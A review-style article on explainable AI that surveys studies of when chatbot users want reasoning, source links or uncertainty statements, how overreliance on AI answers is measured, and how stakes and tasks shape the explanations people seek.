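# When users want an AI to explain its answers, and when they prefer a short or unexplained one

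## What counts as an explanation of an AI answer, and how is the need for one measured?

An AI chatbot may give only an answer, or it may add the steps that lead to it, links to outside pages, or a warning that the answer could be wrong. The study of such additions, now called explainable AI, dates back to the medical advice programs of the 1970s. Much of the recent work concerns language models, which learn from large amounts of text and reply in ordinary prose. People want different additions at different times, and the ones they like do not always help them.

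Two people may ask an AI, in identical words, whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. One asks because a character in a novel has died of the combination. She needs only "No, together they raise the risk of serious bleeding", and a wrong answer would do her no harm. The other takes warfarin, has a headache and is holding an ibuprofen tablet. She has reason to want a link to the official leaflet, perhaps some sign of how reliable the answer is, and an explanation of how the drugs interact, so that she can judge whether a single tablet matters. The two have different stakes, meaning how much harm a wrong answer does once someone acts on it, and to whom. No single length of reply suits both, because the detail the patient needs would waste the novel reader's time, and the short answer would give the patient nothing to check.

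### What a system can show

In the broad sense, an explanation is anything a system presents with an answer to show why the answer is right or how the model produced it. Some studies call an answer without an explanation "black-box" or "opaque".

| What the system shows | What it is | For the warfarin question |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained answer | The answer alone | "No, avoid the combination." |
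| Justification | An argument that the answer is correct, with no claim about how the model reached it | "Both drugs impair clotting, and ibuprofen also irritates the stomach lining." |
| Reasoning trace, or chain of thought | The text a model generates before its answer | Several paragraphs on drug classes and doses, with false starts |
| Reasoning summary | A shorter, rewritten version of the trace, which appears in its place | "Compared the bleeding risks of the two drugs" |
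| Post-hoc explanation | Text that a model generates after the answer, to support it | The reply when the user asks "Why?" |
| Source link | A clickable reference to outside material in support of a claim | A link to the warfarin leaflet |
| Statement of uncertainty | Words or a number on how likely the answer is to be right | "I'm fairly sure, but ask a pharmacist." |

The rows overlap because most of the names refer only to where a piece of text came from. Whether a text is a justification or a process explanation depends on what it purports to be. A process explanation purports to describe how the model reached its answer. A post-hoc explanation can be either type. For example, "Because both drugs impair clotting" is a justification, while "I compared their effects on clotting" is a process explanation, whether or not it is true. Readers easily take a reasoning trace for a process explanation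 because the model wrote it before the answer.

### Why the answer is right, and why the model gave it

Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, separate two meanings of "why": "How did the model arrive at this output?" and "Why does this make sense?" In their example, a loan officer may need a list of weighted factors for the regulator and a readable account of the same decision for the applicant.

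The distinction between listing a program's steps and justifying them dates back to at least 1981, when Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* described a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. The program could print its steps, such as setting a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 because the patient's calcium was high. It could not print the reason for that step, which is that high calcium makes the heart more prone to dangerous rhythms under the drug. The programmers knew this, but the program could calculate doses without it, so they had no need to put it in the code.

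The classifiers of the 2000s and 2010s, programs that learn from data to sort cases into categories, often had no readable steps to print. Researchers built separate tools to look inside them. The best known, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each input, such as age or blood pressure, pushed a prediction up or down. Language models, by contrast, rarely give an answer alone, as Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) note in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Their answers usually include a fluent justification that nobody asked for. The digitalis program could not produce one, but its explanations were linked to the code it ran, and a language model's explanations lack that link. Kim and colleagues therefore define an explanation as the supporting detail on why an answer is correct, and assume nothing about whether it describes how the model reached that answer.

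*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) argues that when a user asks a model to explain its last answer, the model only runs again and predicts more text. If it has no access to the parameters and activations that produced the answer, the new text cannot be a report on them. Sarkar cites the New York lawyers who filed a brief with invented cases after asking ChatGPT whether the cases were real and being told that they were. The argument depends on the model lacking access to its earlier parameters and activations, which experiments can probe. It applies less strongly to a reasoning trace, which exists before the answer and is part of the model's input when it writes the answer.

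Sarkar would keep such text but relabel it, because it can still help a user think. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, likewise recommend treating a model's explanations as arguments to weigh. They also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which seems too strong for the patient with the tablet. If the point about clotting is sound and she can check it in the leaflet, it helps her regardless of how the model reached its answer. How the model reached it matters to her in narrower cases, such as when it overlooked the warfarin or gave the answer her wording hinted at.

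Those cases concern faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what determined the model's answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They also ask researchers to stop treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so a critic can always find a case where it departs from the model's computation. It is more useful to ask whether the explanation is faithful enough for the task and the kind of input.

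Readers cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness just by reading it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates DeepSeek R1's answers to hard science problems. Some participants saw R1's reasoning trace, while others saw an argument for the answer written afterwards by a different model, DeepSeek V3, which had no part in producing the answer. Asked whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, participants said yes for 83% of the arguments and 56.5% of the traces.

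Better decisions don't prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a hypothetical tool that claims to highlight the words behind a model's prediction. It highlights random content words when the prediction is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation and would make fewer mistakes, though every highlight was false. That leaves indirect tests on the model itself. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating these tests as an open problem, because their results can vary with the task and the model.

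Source links have the same gap. A model may answer from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cite any document that agrees. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) uses this example to show that a citation can be correct, because the document supports the claim, but unfaithful, because the answer did not depend on the document. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) copied four words from a small model's answer into a passage it had not cited, then ran the model again. On three Wikipedia-based question sets, the citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of claims, even though the passage that supported the claim was still there. On a set built from web pages, it moved for 3%. A user who wants to know whether a claim is true needs only a correct citation, even if it is unfaithful. *LLM Self-Explanations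 Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) points out that a statement of uncertainty can also be unfaithful, because "I'm uncertain" claims to describe a state of the model.

### Four senses of "need"

The patient might tell an interviewer that she wants the full reasoning but never open it. She might also decide best with a one-line warning, and be entitled to a printed leaflet whatever she prefers. Each of these involves a different sense of "need" and takes a different method to establish.

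Surveys, interviews and ratings record what people say they want, which can differ from what works best for them. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, showed people photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI that was right three times in four gave its own verdict, along with either a list of the ingredients it had recognised or four photographs of similar meals. Participants preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, but they caught the AI's errors better with the photographs. In a companion experiment, participants predicted the AI's verdict instead of judging the meal, and they preferred the photographs. Ratings of an explanation therefore depend partly on the task the researcher sets.

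Researchers can track what people open or click, either in usage logs or in an experiment. Clicks are harder to fake than opinions, but counting them misses the effect of anything people see without clicking. In the main experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of 308 participants never opened a source link, yet some participants wrote that the presence of links made an answer more credible. Click counts also don't show why people opened a link, which they do out of interest in the subject as well as out of doubt.

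To find out whether explanations improve decisions, researchers run controlled experiments in which they assign explanations at random, use questions with known answers, and count how often people end up right. These experiments give the best evidence on whether explanations help, but their conditions are often far from real life. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 used lay people or crowd workers and 7 used a simulated AI. The tasks included sorting hotel reviews and naming birds. A participant who gets a bird wrong may lose a small bonus, so the stakes are much lower than for someone deciding whether to take a tablet. Lab conditions can also change how hard people try. Buçinca and colleagues found signs that people who think aloud for a researcher put in more effort than they otherwise would.

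The last sense of need is what people are owed, which can be established by reading statutes, court decisions and professional codes. Surveys cannot settle it, because a loan applicant has a right to reasons even if most applicants ignore them. But a legal text does not show whether the reasons people receive are useful or true. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation of it. The judge has formally received an explanation, but they call this possibly the worst case of all, because the judge believes it reflects the model's reasoning.

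### Measuring reliance

Most of the experiments on decisions focus on reliance, which means acting on the AI's answer. Reliance differs from trust, which is an attitude, and Raees and Papangelis note that a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. Four ratios describe what a user does with a batch of answers.

$$\text{Reliance} = \frac{\text{answers accepted}}{\text{all answers}}$$

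$$\text{Overreliance} = \frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{all wrong answers}}$$

$$\text{Underreliance} = \frac{\text{right answers rejected}}{\text{all right answers}}$$

$$\text{False trust} = \frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{all answers accepted}}$$

False trust is the term that Palod and colleagues use, and despite its name it counts judgments and not feelings.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and a user accepts 76 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones. Reliance is 91/100, or 91%. Overreliance is 15/20, or 75%. Underreliance is 4/80, or 5%, and false trust is 15/91, or about 16%. It is accurate to report either that this user accepts three quarters of the wrong answers or that about five in six of the answers she accepts are right, but the two descriptions leave very different impressions.

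Reliance, or how often people follow an AI's recommendations, is a poor measure of how well they decide. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two thirds of the time and people who follow it two thirds of the time. When there are two options, these people are always right if they reject only the AI's errors, but right only a third of the time if every recommendation they reject is correct.

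A preliminary study by Kim and colleagues produced results much like the worked example. In June 2024, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT. Its first reply was right in 34 cases, and participants went along with 33 of them. It was wrong in 13 cases, and they went along with 9. That makes overreliance 69%, underreliance 3% and false trust 21%, but the numbers are too small to support firm conclusions.

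False trust is hard to compare between studies because it changes with the model's accuracy even when the user's behaviour stays the same. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right, $o$ overreliance and $u$ underreliance.

$$\text{False trust} = \frac{o(1-a)}{o(1-a) + (1-u)a}$$

Keep the user from the worked example, with overreliance at 75% and underreliance at 5%, and change only the model:

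| Model's accuracy | Right answers accepted, per 1,000 answers | Wrong answers accepted, per 1,000 answers | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 375 | 44% |
| 80% | 760 | 150 | 16% |
| 96% | 912 | 30 | 3% |

The user is equally discerning in the top and bottom rows. Palod and colleagues gave each participant four right answers and four wrong ones because false trust is rare with a near-perfect model. Participants who saw answers alone accepted 60.4% of the right ones and 54.2% of the wrong ones, so false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was 47.3%. With the same acceptance rates and a model that is right 95% of the time, it would be 4.5%, though people might well grow less careful with such a model, which would raise the figure. Reports of false trust should therefore include the model's accuracy.

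Researchers do not agree on a formula for overreliance. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, and some of the measures in use depend on that first answer. Suppose the hundred questions above were yes-or-no questions and the user had written down a guess for each. On the 20 that the AI got wrong, she had made the same mistake 9 times and guessed correctly 11 times. She gave up 6 of those correct guesses and kept 5. On the 80 that the AI got right, she had guessed wrong 19 times, and she switched to the AI's answer in 15 of those cases. As before, she accepted 15 wrong answers and 76 right ones.

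One formula in the review measures overreliance as the share of initial disagreements with the AI in which the user abandons a correct guess. Her overreliance is then 6/30, or 20%, compared with 75% by the simple ratio. By the companion formula, her underreliance is 4/30, or 13%, compared with 5%. The overreliance formula leaves out the 9 mistakes she shared with the AI, which is reasonable because she would have made them without it. But this means it doesn't measure the benefit of an explanation that would have alerted her to those mistakes.

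Some researchers skip these ratios and measure whether the person and the AI together do better than the person alone, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025). The user was right 72 times in 100 on her own and 81 times with the AI. That is a clear gain, but she would have been right 80 times if she had accepted every AI answer unread.

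## Do people want explanations more when more is at stake?

People say they want explanations more when more is at stake. In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) report seven studies, with 2,475 participants, on when the public wants AI to be explainable. In the first, 170 Americans each read short descriptions of twenty uses of AI and rated how important it was that the AI be explainable "even if it performs accurately", from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (extremely important). The median was 5 for parole review, 3 for political news reporting and 2 for organising pictures. Ratings did not differ detectably between an AI that made the decision and one that only advised a human.

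"Explainable" meant that people could know, in non-technical terms, how the AI arrived at its decision. The ratings cover only this kind of explanation, so they don't show whether the same people would want an argument that an answer is right or a link to check it.

Two follow-up studies surveyed 258 people in the United States and 246 in Britain, in samples that matched each country's population on age, sex and ethnicity. Nine raters who did not know the hypotheses had sorted the uses of AI into low, medium and high stakes. Participants rated explainability 1.49 points higher for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones in the United States and 1.52 points higher in Britain, a large difference on a scale that spans only four points. More than half of the difference (0.93 and 0.95 points) was between low and medium stakes, so people say they want reasons even for decisions less serious than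 those about prison or surgery.

Parole review and photo sorting differ in more than their stakes, though. Many high-stakes uses also ration something scarce, such as jobs or medical care, and people who lose out want to know that the process was fair. To separate stakes from scarcity, Nussberger and colleagues wrote four versions of each of five scenarios. In one scenario, an AI allocated flu vaccines. The flu was either mild or deadly, and the vaccine supply was either plentiful or very limited. High stakes raised the ratings of 84 participants by 0.85 points and scarcity raised them by 0.49, and neither effect depended on the other. This is the best evidence that stakes themselves matter, but it comes from a small group who saw all four versions and could easily tell what was changing. Another 36 recruits failed the comprehension checks.

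### When an explanation costs accuracy

Participants can rate both accuracy and explanation as extremely important, so Nussberger and colleagues also made people trade one for the other. They used a slider with an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" at one end, and an AI that was completely explainable but not at all accurate at the other. Both a group of 112 crowd workers and a representative sample of 1,344 Americans leaned modestly towards accuracy, leaving the slider about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint on average.

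High stakes made people favour accuracy over explanation slightly more, even though high stakes had also made them rate explanation as more important. This reversal is the study's best-known result, but the effect is small. It was 0.12 standard deviations when each participant saw every version of a scenario, and 0.06 when each saw only one, which the researchers call extremely small. At 0.06, a randomly chosen high-stakes response would lean further towards accuracy than a randomly chosen low-stakes response about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 if stakes made no difference. The safer conclusion is that people lean towards accuracy at any level of stakes, and that raising the stakes does not make them give up accuracy for an explanation.

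The two findings are compatible, because a patient with more to lose has more reason to want both the right answer and an explanation of why it is right. In another of the studies, 261 Americans rated how much explanation mattered for models that were right 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. The ratings fell only slightly as accuracy rose, and the average never dropped below 3.72. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that the slider may also have biased responses towards accuracy, because the instructions defined accuracy in terms of making fewer mistakes.

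Whether people want an explanation also depends on what the decision is about. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry, where 36 members of the public spent five days hearing experts and debating. For each of four scenarios, the jurors chose between a system that was less accurate than a human expert but gave full explanations, one that matched the expert and gave partial explanations, and one that was more accurate than the expert but gave no explanations. The system without explanations won 86% of the votes for diagnosing strokes and 92% for allocating kidneys, but only 25% for recruitment and 22% for criminal justice.

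Stakes alone cannot explain this split, since a criminal justice decision can take away years of someone's freedom. The jurors' reasons had more to do with what someone could do with an explanation. A rejected job applicant who learns the reason can improve the next application, and reasons can help people find bias in a system. In the kidney scenario, one group wrote, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". Thirty-six jurors are too few for precise percentages, and the two juries voted differently on recruitment. But the gap between the medical scenarios and the others is too wide to be due to a few votes.

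A much larger British survey suggests the opposite. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* reports on 3,513 adults from a randomly recruited panel, surveyed in October and November 2024. When asked to choose between accuracy and explainability, the public put explainability first. Part of the disagreement may come from the answer options, because 31% preferred humans to make and explain the decisions. Someone who objects to any AI decision could choose that answer, but could not express that view on Nussberger's slider. The respondents had also just answered questions about AI in policing, welfare and lending, which resemble the scenarios where the jurors wanted reasons.

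The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports that 61% of respondents to the same survey, which the institute commissioned with the Alan Turing Institute, would be more comfortable with AI if they could learn how it had made decisions about them. A procedure for appealing against decisions was chosen by 65%, and laws and regulation by 72%. Explanation is one of several safeguards people ask for, and in some of these settings the law requires it whatever they prefer. The public does seem to prefer accuracy to explanation in medical diagnosis, but the evidence does not justify assuming the same for every high-stakes decision.

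### Trust in the system, and the effect of bad news

Asking people directly whether explanations are important encourages them to say yes. Ashoori and Weisz (2019), in *In AI We Trust?*, took a less direct approach, giving 320 crowd workers two scenarios each, one about using AI to set a prison sentence and one about using it to plan a customer's meals. Each scenario stated either that someone examining the model could understand exactly why it made a decision or that nobody could. This detail and others varied at random. Participants rated how trustworthy the process was on a four-point scale.

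Participants trusted the AI more for meals than for prison sentences (an average of 2.4 versus 2.0), and more when the model was understandable than when it was opaque (2.4 versus 2.1). If people needed explanations more at high stakes, understandability should have increased trust more in the prison scenario than in the meal scenario, but Ashoori and Weisz found no significant interaction. One participant did draw the distinction, writing that being given a taco instead of a pizza without knowing why was not nearly as bad as being sent to prison for life without knowing why. A small interaction could have gone undetected with 640 ratings. Meals also differ from prison in ways other than stakes. For example, some participants objected to an AI without empathy passing sentence, but none raised this objection about meals.

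Participants in that study saw only a sentence saying that an explanation was possible, not an explanation itself. A sentence promising information about the training and test data raised trust at least as much, from 2.0 to 2.4. The participants may have been responding to openness in general, in which case the result is weak evidence for any particular kind of explanation.

Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, showed people explanations and asked which of two they thought a fictional loan applicant would prefer. Each of the 960 participants saw one type of decision: a laptop loan of $900 to $2,500 or a mortgage of $100,000 to $180,000, either granted or denied. Some explanations were counterfactual, meaning they stated what would have changed the decision, such as a higher income. Others ranked the factors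 behind the decision, sometimes including factors that had counted against it. The explanations listed three or six factors, in specific or general terms.

From the choices, the researchers estimated a score for each feature of an explanation. In their model, the probability that someone chooses the first explanation depends on the difference between the two total scores, $u_1$ and $u_2$:

$$P(\text{first}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_1 - u_2)}}$$

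The table applies this formula to the average scores, for pairs of explanations that are otherwise alike.

| Predicted choice | Laptop loan granted | Mortgage granted | Laptop loan denied | Mortgage denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual over a ranking of factors for and against | 14% | 17% | 43% | 51% |
| Six factors over three | 68% | 67% | 52% | 64% |
| Specific factors over general ones | 73% | 72% | 73% | 79% |

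Whether the loan was approved affected which form of explanation people preferred far more than the size of the loan did. A description of how the decision could have gone the other way can show a rejected applicant what to change, but it is of little use to a successful one. The second row has the clearest sign that stakes matter. People wanted the longer list after a refused mortgage but hardly cared after a refused laptop loan, though the uncertainty ranges for the two estimates overlap. Because every choice was between two explanations, the study cannot show whether higher stakes make people want an explanation at all.

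### What chatbot users say

Nussberger and colleagues finished collecting data in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. Most of these studies also asked people to imagine an AI making a decision about someone, whereas a chatbot user asks her own question, decides what to do with the answer, and can ask for more explanation.

The closest recent match is a survey of 1,000 American adults who used a chatbot at least once a month, conducted in May 2025 by Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*. It asked how important it would be to know when the chatbot was not confident in its answer. The shares who rated this as important were:

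| Topic | Share |
|---|---|
| Health or medical advice | 79% |
| Legal matters | 77% |
| Financial planning | 72% |
| Everyday needs, such as recipes and trips | 59% |
| Relationship and family advice | 58% |
| Role-play, entertainment or games | 42% |

The order is roughly what the older studies would lead us to expect, though this question was only about statements of uncertainty. Most people wanted such a statement even for recipes. In Warren and colleagues' interviews with eight users aged 16 to 29, participants said a "high confidence" label would often be enough for a simple question, but a percentage was better for a complicated or consequential one. One participant said he would want the figure to be 100% for a question about his own health, which no system could honestly promise.

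High stakes are a less common motive for checking answers than these ratings suggest. In the survey, 38.9% said they double-checked because a subject was important or high-stakes, while 58.5% wanted accurate information for themselves and 52.2% wanted it before sharing it with others. Respondents could choose several reasons, and the reasons can overlap, since someone who wants accurate information for herself may well be thinking of a high-stakes question.

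Surveys give different figures for how many users check AI answers. According to TechTarget's *90% of patients re-check AI chatbot health info with other sources*, nine in ten AI users in a Merck Manuals survey of more than 2,000 patients took steps to verify what chatbots told them. F-Secure (2026), a security company, reports that 89.5% of users consider checking mostly or fully their own responsibility, but only 29.9% check regularly. Merck Manuals and F-Secure both have products to promote, and both figures depend on what people remember or admit. The figures are compatible if most people check sometimes but few check regularly. Warren and colleagues found that pattern among their 1,000 respondents, of whom 39 never verified answers, 14 always did, and the rest fell in between.

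A serious topic doesn't always make people want a long answer. PBS reports that most Americans who use AI for health want immediate answers, according to a Gallup survey. One user PBS interviewed asks ChatGPT whether something is serious before booking an appointment. A June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults found that nearly all of those who use chatbots for health consider the information at least somewhat helpful. Ratings by topic also group the warfarin patient's question with the novel reader's, since both are about health.

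### Do higher stakes make people more careful?

People with more to lose might read an answer more critically and so make better use of any information that comes with it. In a relevant experiment, Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about houseplant care, a simple physics calculation or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Some saw a correct answer and others a wrong one. The wrong labetalol answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day, five times the correct dose.

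Participants trusted the medical answers least, whatever confidence label or sources came with them. But they were not noticeably better at telling right medical answers from wrong ones. Across the three topics, they rated the accuracy of correct answers 3.78 out of 5 on average and wrong answers 3.63. Among participants who saw an indication of confidence, this small gap did not vary significantly with the topic. Such general suspicion may protect people from some wrong answers, but it also leads them to reject some right ones. Participants rated the physics answer, which showed its working, highest for giving enough information to judge its accuracy. The medical answer had no working to show, and participants were not about to take the drug themselves.

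In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) gave participants a personal reason to be right. They diagnosed a made-up bone disease in imaginary creatures built from blocks, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right on 28 of 40 images. The analysis included 52 people. The 24 in the low-stakes group could earn a £1.50 bonus, which would shrink if their accuracy fell below 75%. The 28 in the high-stakes group could earn £4.50, which would shrink if their accuracy fell below 90% and disappear at 75%. The high-stakes group also read that the disease was life-threatening and its treatment invasive, while the low-stakes group read that it was mild.

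Johnson expected higher stakes to reduce overreliance, but the high-stakes group accepted more of the AI's wrong answers. They also took longer over each diagnosis with the AI and were no more accurate overall. When participants had been right on their own and the AI was wrong, the median participant kept the right answer 42% of the time at low stakes and 33% at high stakes, a difference just short of statistical significance. In the low-stakes group, one standard deviation of extra time went with roughly triple the odds of keeping a correct diagnosis. In the high-stakes group, by the reported estimates, extra time made almost no difference.

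Johnson suggests that people who feel unsure and under pressure may defer to the AI to share the responsibility. That is plausible, but the experiment was small, and the high-stakes group also had a stricter target, which may have made them doubt their own ability. Both groups gave the importance of the task a median rating of 5 out of 5, so the high-stakes group may not have felt that more was at stake.

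A much larger set of experiments, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), gives a more encouraging result. The researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and let them decline to answer any question. They chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong, so following it could not be a sensible way to save effort. In the first two experiments, which had no stakes, participants without AI declined 36% and 44% of the questions, while those who could consult the AI declined 6% and 3%.

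The next three experiments added payments for some participants, who gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and neither gained nor lost money for "I don't know". The first of these experiments stated the payment rule only once and asked people how confident they were. The second repeated the rule with every question, and the third also showed the AI's answer automatically. In the table, each arrow goes from the result without stakes to the result with stakes.

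| Experiment | "Don't know", without AI | "Don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments announced once | 17% → 21% | 1% → 2% | 28% → 33% | 10% → 17% |
| Payments repeated | 32% → 41% | 2% → 8% | 28% → 27% | 11% → 16% |
| AI answer automatic | 35% → 39% | 1% → 7% | 27% → 27% | 7% → 14% |

With money at stake, participants who could choose whether to consult the AI did so less often. For example, when each question came with reminders, they consulted it on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. They also gave more correct answers, though still far fewer than people without AI. In the last two experiments, stakes raised the share of "I don't know" answers by about six points, but without stakes that share had been more than thirty points lower than in the group that had no AI. In the experiment that measured confidence, the AI raised it from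 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale without stakes, and from 38 to 74 with them.

Marcoccia and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong advice when the stakes were higher, while Johnson found that they relied on it more. Marcoccia and colleagues' result deserves more weight, because their experiments were far larger and the gain in accuracy among AI users appeared three times. The tasks may also explain part of the disagreement. People who doubted the AI about a film could rely on memory or decline to answer, whereas Johnson's participants had to call each creature healthy or sick, using rules they had just learned. More care probably helps most when people have something to check the answer against. But the film questions were chosen so that the AI would get them wrong, and with an AI that is usually right, the same caution could lead people to reject good advice.

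Neither experiment included explanations, so neither shows whether people with more at stake read them more closely or use them better. The sums were also small. A participant in the film experiments could gain or lose at most 60 cents, and Johnson's larger bonus was £4.50. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) points out that earlier experiments often used serious subjects, such as loan defaults, but participants faced no tangible consequences for their judgements. Real danger might make people more careful than a bonus does, but it might also make them hurried or frightened, and some people avoid explanations when money is at stake.

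Habit may limit the effect of stakes. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave fact-checking tools to people who were searching for information with a chatbot. Whether they used the tools depended on the person, with some always checking the answers and others never doing so.

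## Which tasks and which people call for which kind of explanation?

The patient with the ibuprofen tablet may want to know why the two drugs interact, how sure the chatbot is, whether the official leaflet agrees, and what she could take instead. Three more paragraphs about clotting would help with only the first question. The amount of explanation is therefore a poor measure of what people need, because a chain of reasoning, a link and a list of alternatives answer different questions.

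### Explanations as answers to questions

A better approach is to start from the user's question and choose the explanation that answers it. *Information That Matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) describes how this approach developed. Lim and Dey listed five questions that users of a new system may ask: what, why, why not, what if and how to. A rejected loan applicant might ask what the system does with an application, why it refused hers, why it did not offer a smaller loan, what would happen if she asked for less, and how to get approved next time. Liao and colleagues (2020) later compiled a longer list of typical questions, the XAI (explainable AI) Question Bank, which includes "What kind of output does the system give?" With chatbots, it is also especially important to know how certain an answer is and what evidence supports it.

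Even "why" can have several meanings. In an example from Schmude and colleagues, an alarm clock buzzes because a circuit closed, because it is meant to go off at the set time, and because its owner wants enough time before work. All three answers are true, but someone asking about the owner's plans learns nothing from an explanation of the wiring.

The same team saw this difference in interviews with 24 people recruited at a job agency and in an apartment complex of mostly retirees. Participants who saw high risks in an AI system asked about the intentions behind it, while those who saw low risks asked how it worked. Each participant had to decide whether an institution should adopt an AI system, either one that predicts people's job prospects or a wristband that monitors older people's health. They had two 15-minute periods to ask questions, which a researcher answered aloud, and they received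 the XAI Question Bank only for the second.

A reasoning trace or a list of weighted factors cannot answer a question about intentions, because the intentions are those of the institution that wants to use the system. But the interviews don't show that perceived risk causes such questions. Someone who already distrusts an institution may both see more risk and wonder more about its motives. Participants also grew more confident after hearing the answers, even though some had trouble judging how well they had understood them, so their confidence is weak evidence that the answers met their needs.

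### How the task changes the question

In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI products and 56 who work on AI policy. Participants read about a situation and chose the three features they would find most useful in it. Everyone started with the same low-stakes request for information, and all three groups most often chose sources, an explanation and an indication of confidence. Each group then considered a more serious situation that suited its role.

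When users had a health question, the share who wanted to know what the system should and should not be used for rose from 12% to 44%. When builders had to choose between AI models, the share interested in these limits rose from 15% to 38%. The share of builders who picked at least one feature about how a developer tests and governs its models, such as independent audits or details of the training data, also rose, from 56% to 77%.

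Policymakers' choices stayed much the same when they considered a chatbot's answer to a policy question, although this situation was also meant to be high-stakes. Smith and colleagues suggest that the policymakers were still assessing an answer, as in the first situation, whereas the builders had moved on to choosing a product. This is some evidence that the task matters separately from the stakes. However, each group saw a different second situation, so the survey cannot fully separate the effect of the task from that of the person. Participants also had to choose three features each time, so nobody could say that they wanted none.

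In *Invisible Users*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2023) looked more closely at what people want to do with an explanation. In 2019 they interviewed 32 people without technical knowledge of AI, for about an hour each. The interviews covered four tasks: estimating the price of one's house, checking one's risk of diabetes, deciding whether to buy a self-driving car, and studying for a biology exam with a program that recognises birds. For each goal, such as checking for bias, participants first said what information they would need. They then ranked cards showing different forms of explanation.

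A list of the factors behind the AI's prediction, with the importance of each, came closest to an all-purpose explanation. Participants chose it more than half the time for eight of the eleven goals. Other goals called for something more specific:

- To get a better result, such as a lower risk of diabetes, participants looked for factors they could control and ignored the rest.
- To judge whether the car was safe, they wanted to see how it had performed in many test conditions, especially extreme ones. One participant said that information would not help and that he or she would have to ride in the car.
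- To check for bias, they wanted to know whether the AI worked equally well for people like them.
- To learn the birds, they wanted to see what set similar species apart.

The same form of explanation could also serve different purposes. A counterfactual example, which shows a similar case with a different result, showed participants in the diabetes task what to change and participants in the bird task how one species differed from another. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026) also reports that users repeatedly looked for information that would help them predict or change an outcome. A designer who knows only that users like counterfactual examples would not know which features to put in them.

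Participants in Jin and colleagues' study responded to storyboards, and nobody scored their decisions, so the rankings show what people expected to be useful. The cards also predate today's chatbots. The goals are less likely to have dated, since people still want to check an answer, learn from it or get a better result.

The need for an explanation also depended on whether the prediction surprised people. When it matched their expectations, some participants were happy with an unexplained answer, and one would "not even waste my time" on anything more. When it did not, most wanted to know why, and often wanted a list of key factors to compare with their own reasoning. A few were so sure of their own judgement that they would lose trust in the AI and read no further. *Where Information Comes From*, an interview study by the news and technology research centre CNTI, found that chatbot users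 tended to verify an answer when it contradicted their assumptions or when the stakes were high. Users who check only surprising answers can miss a wrong one that matches their own mistake.

### Do people open different explanations for different tasks?

People's stated wishes for explanations vary more clearly from task to task than their use of explanations does. In *User Needs for Explanations of Recommendations*, Tran, Felfernig and colleagues (2023) built three websites, one each for recommending a restaurant, a short holiday tour and a place to live for the next couple of years. Each of the 553 participants used one site, rated its recommendation and could then click a button such as "Why this restaurant?"

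About 64% of participants opened the explanation for a restaurant, 62% for a tour and 59% for a home, averaged over the study's three types of explanation. This order is the opposite of what we would expect if people looked for more explanation when a choice matters more, but the differences were not statistically significant. With roughly 180 people per website, the study could easily have missed a real difference of ten percentage points. Its participants were also mostly students, and their choice of home was hypothetical.

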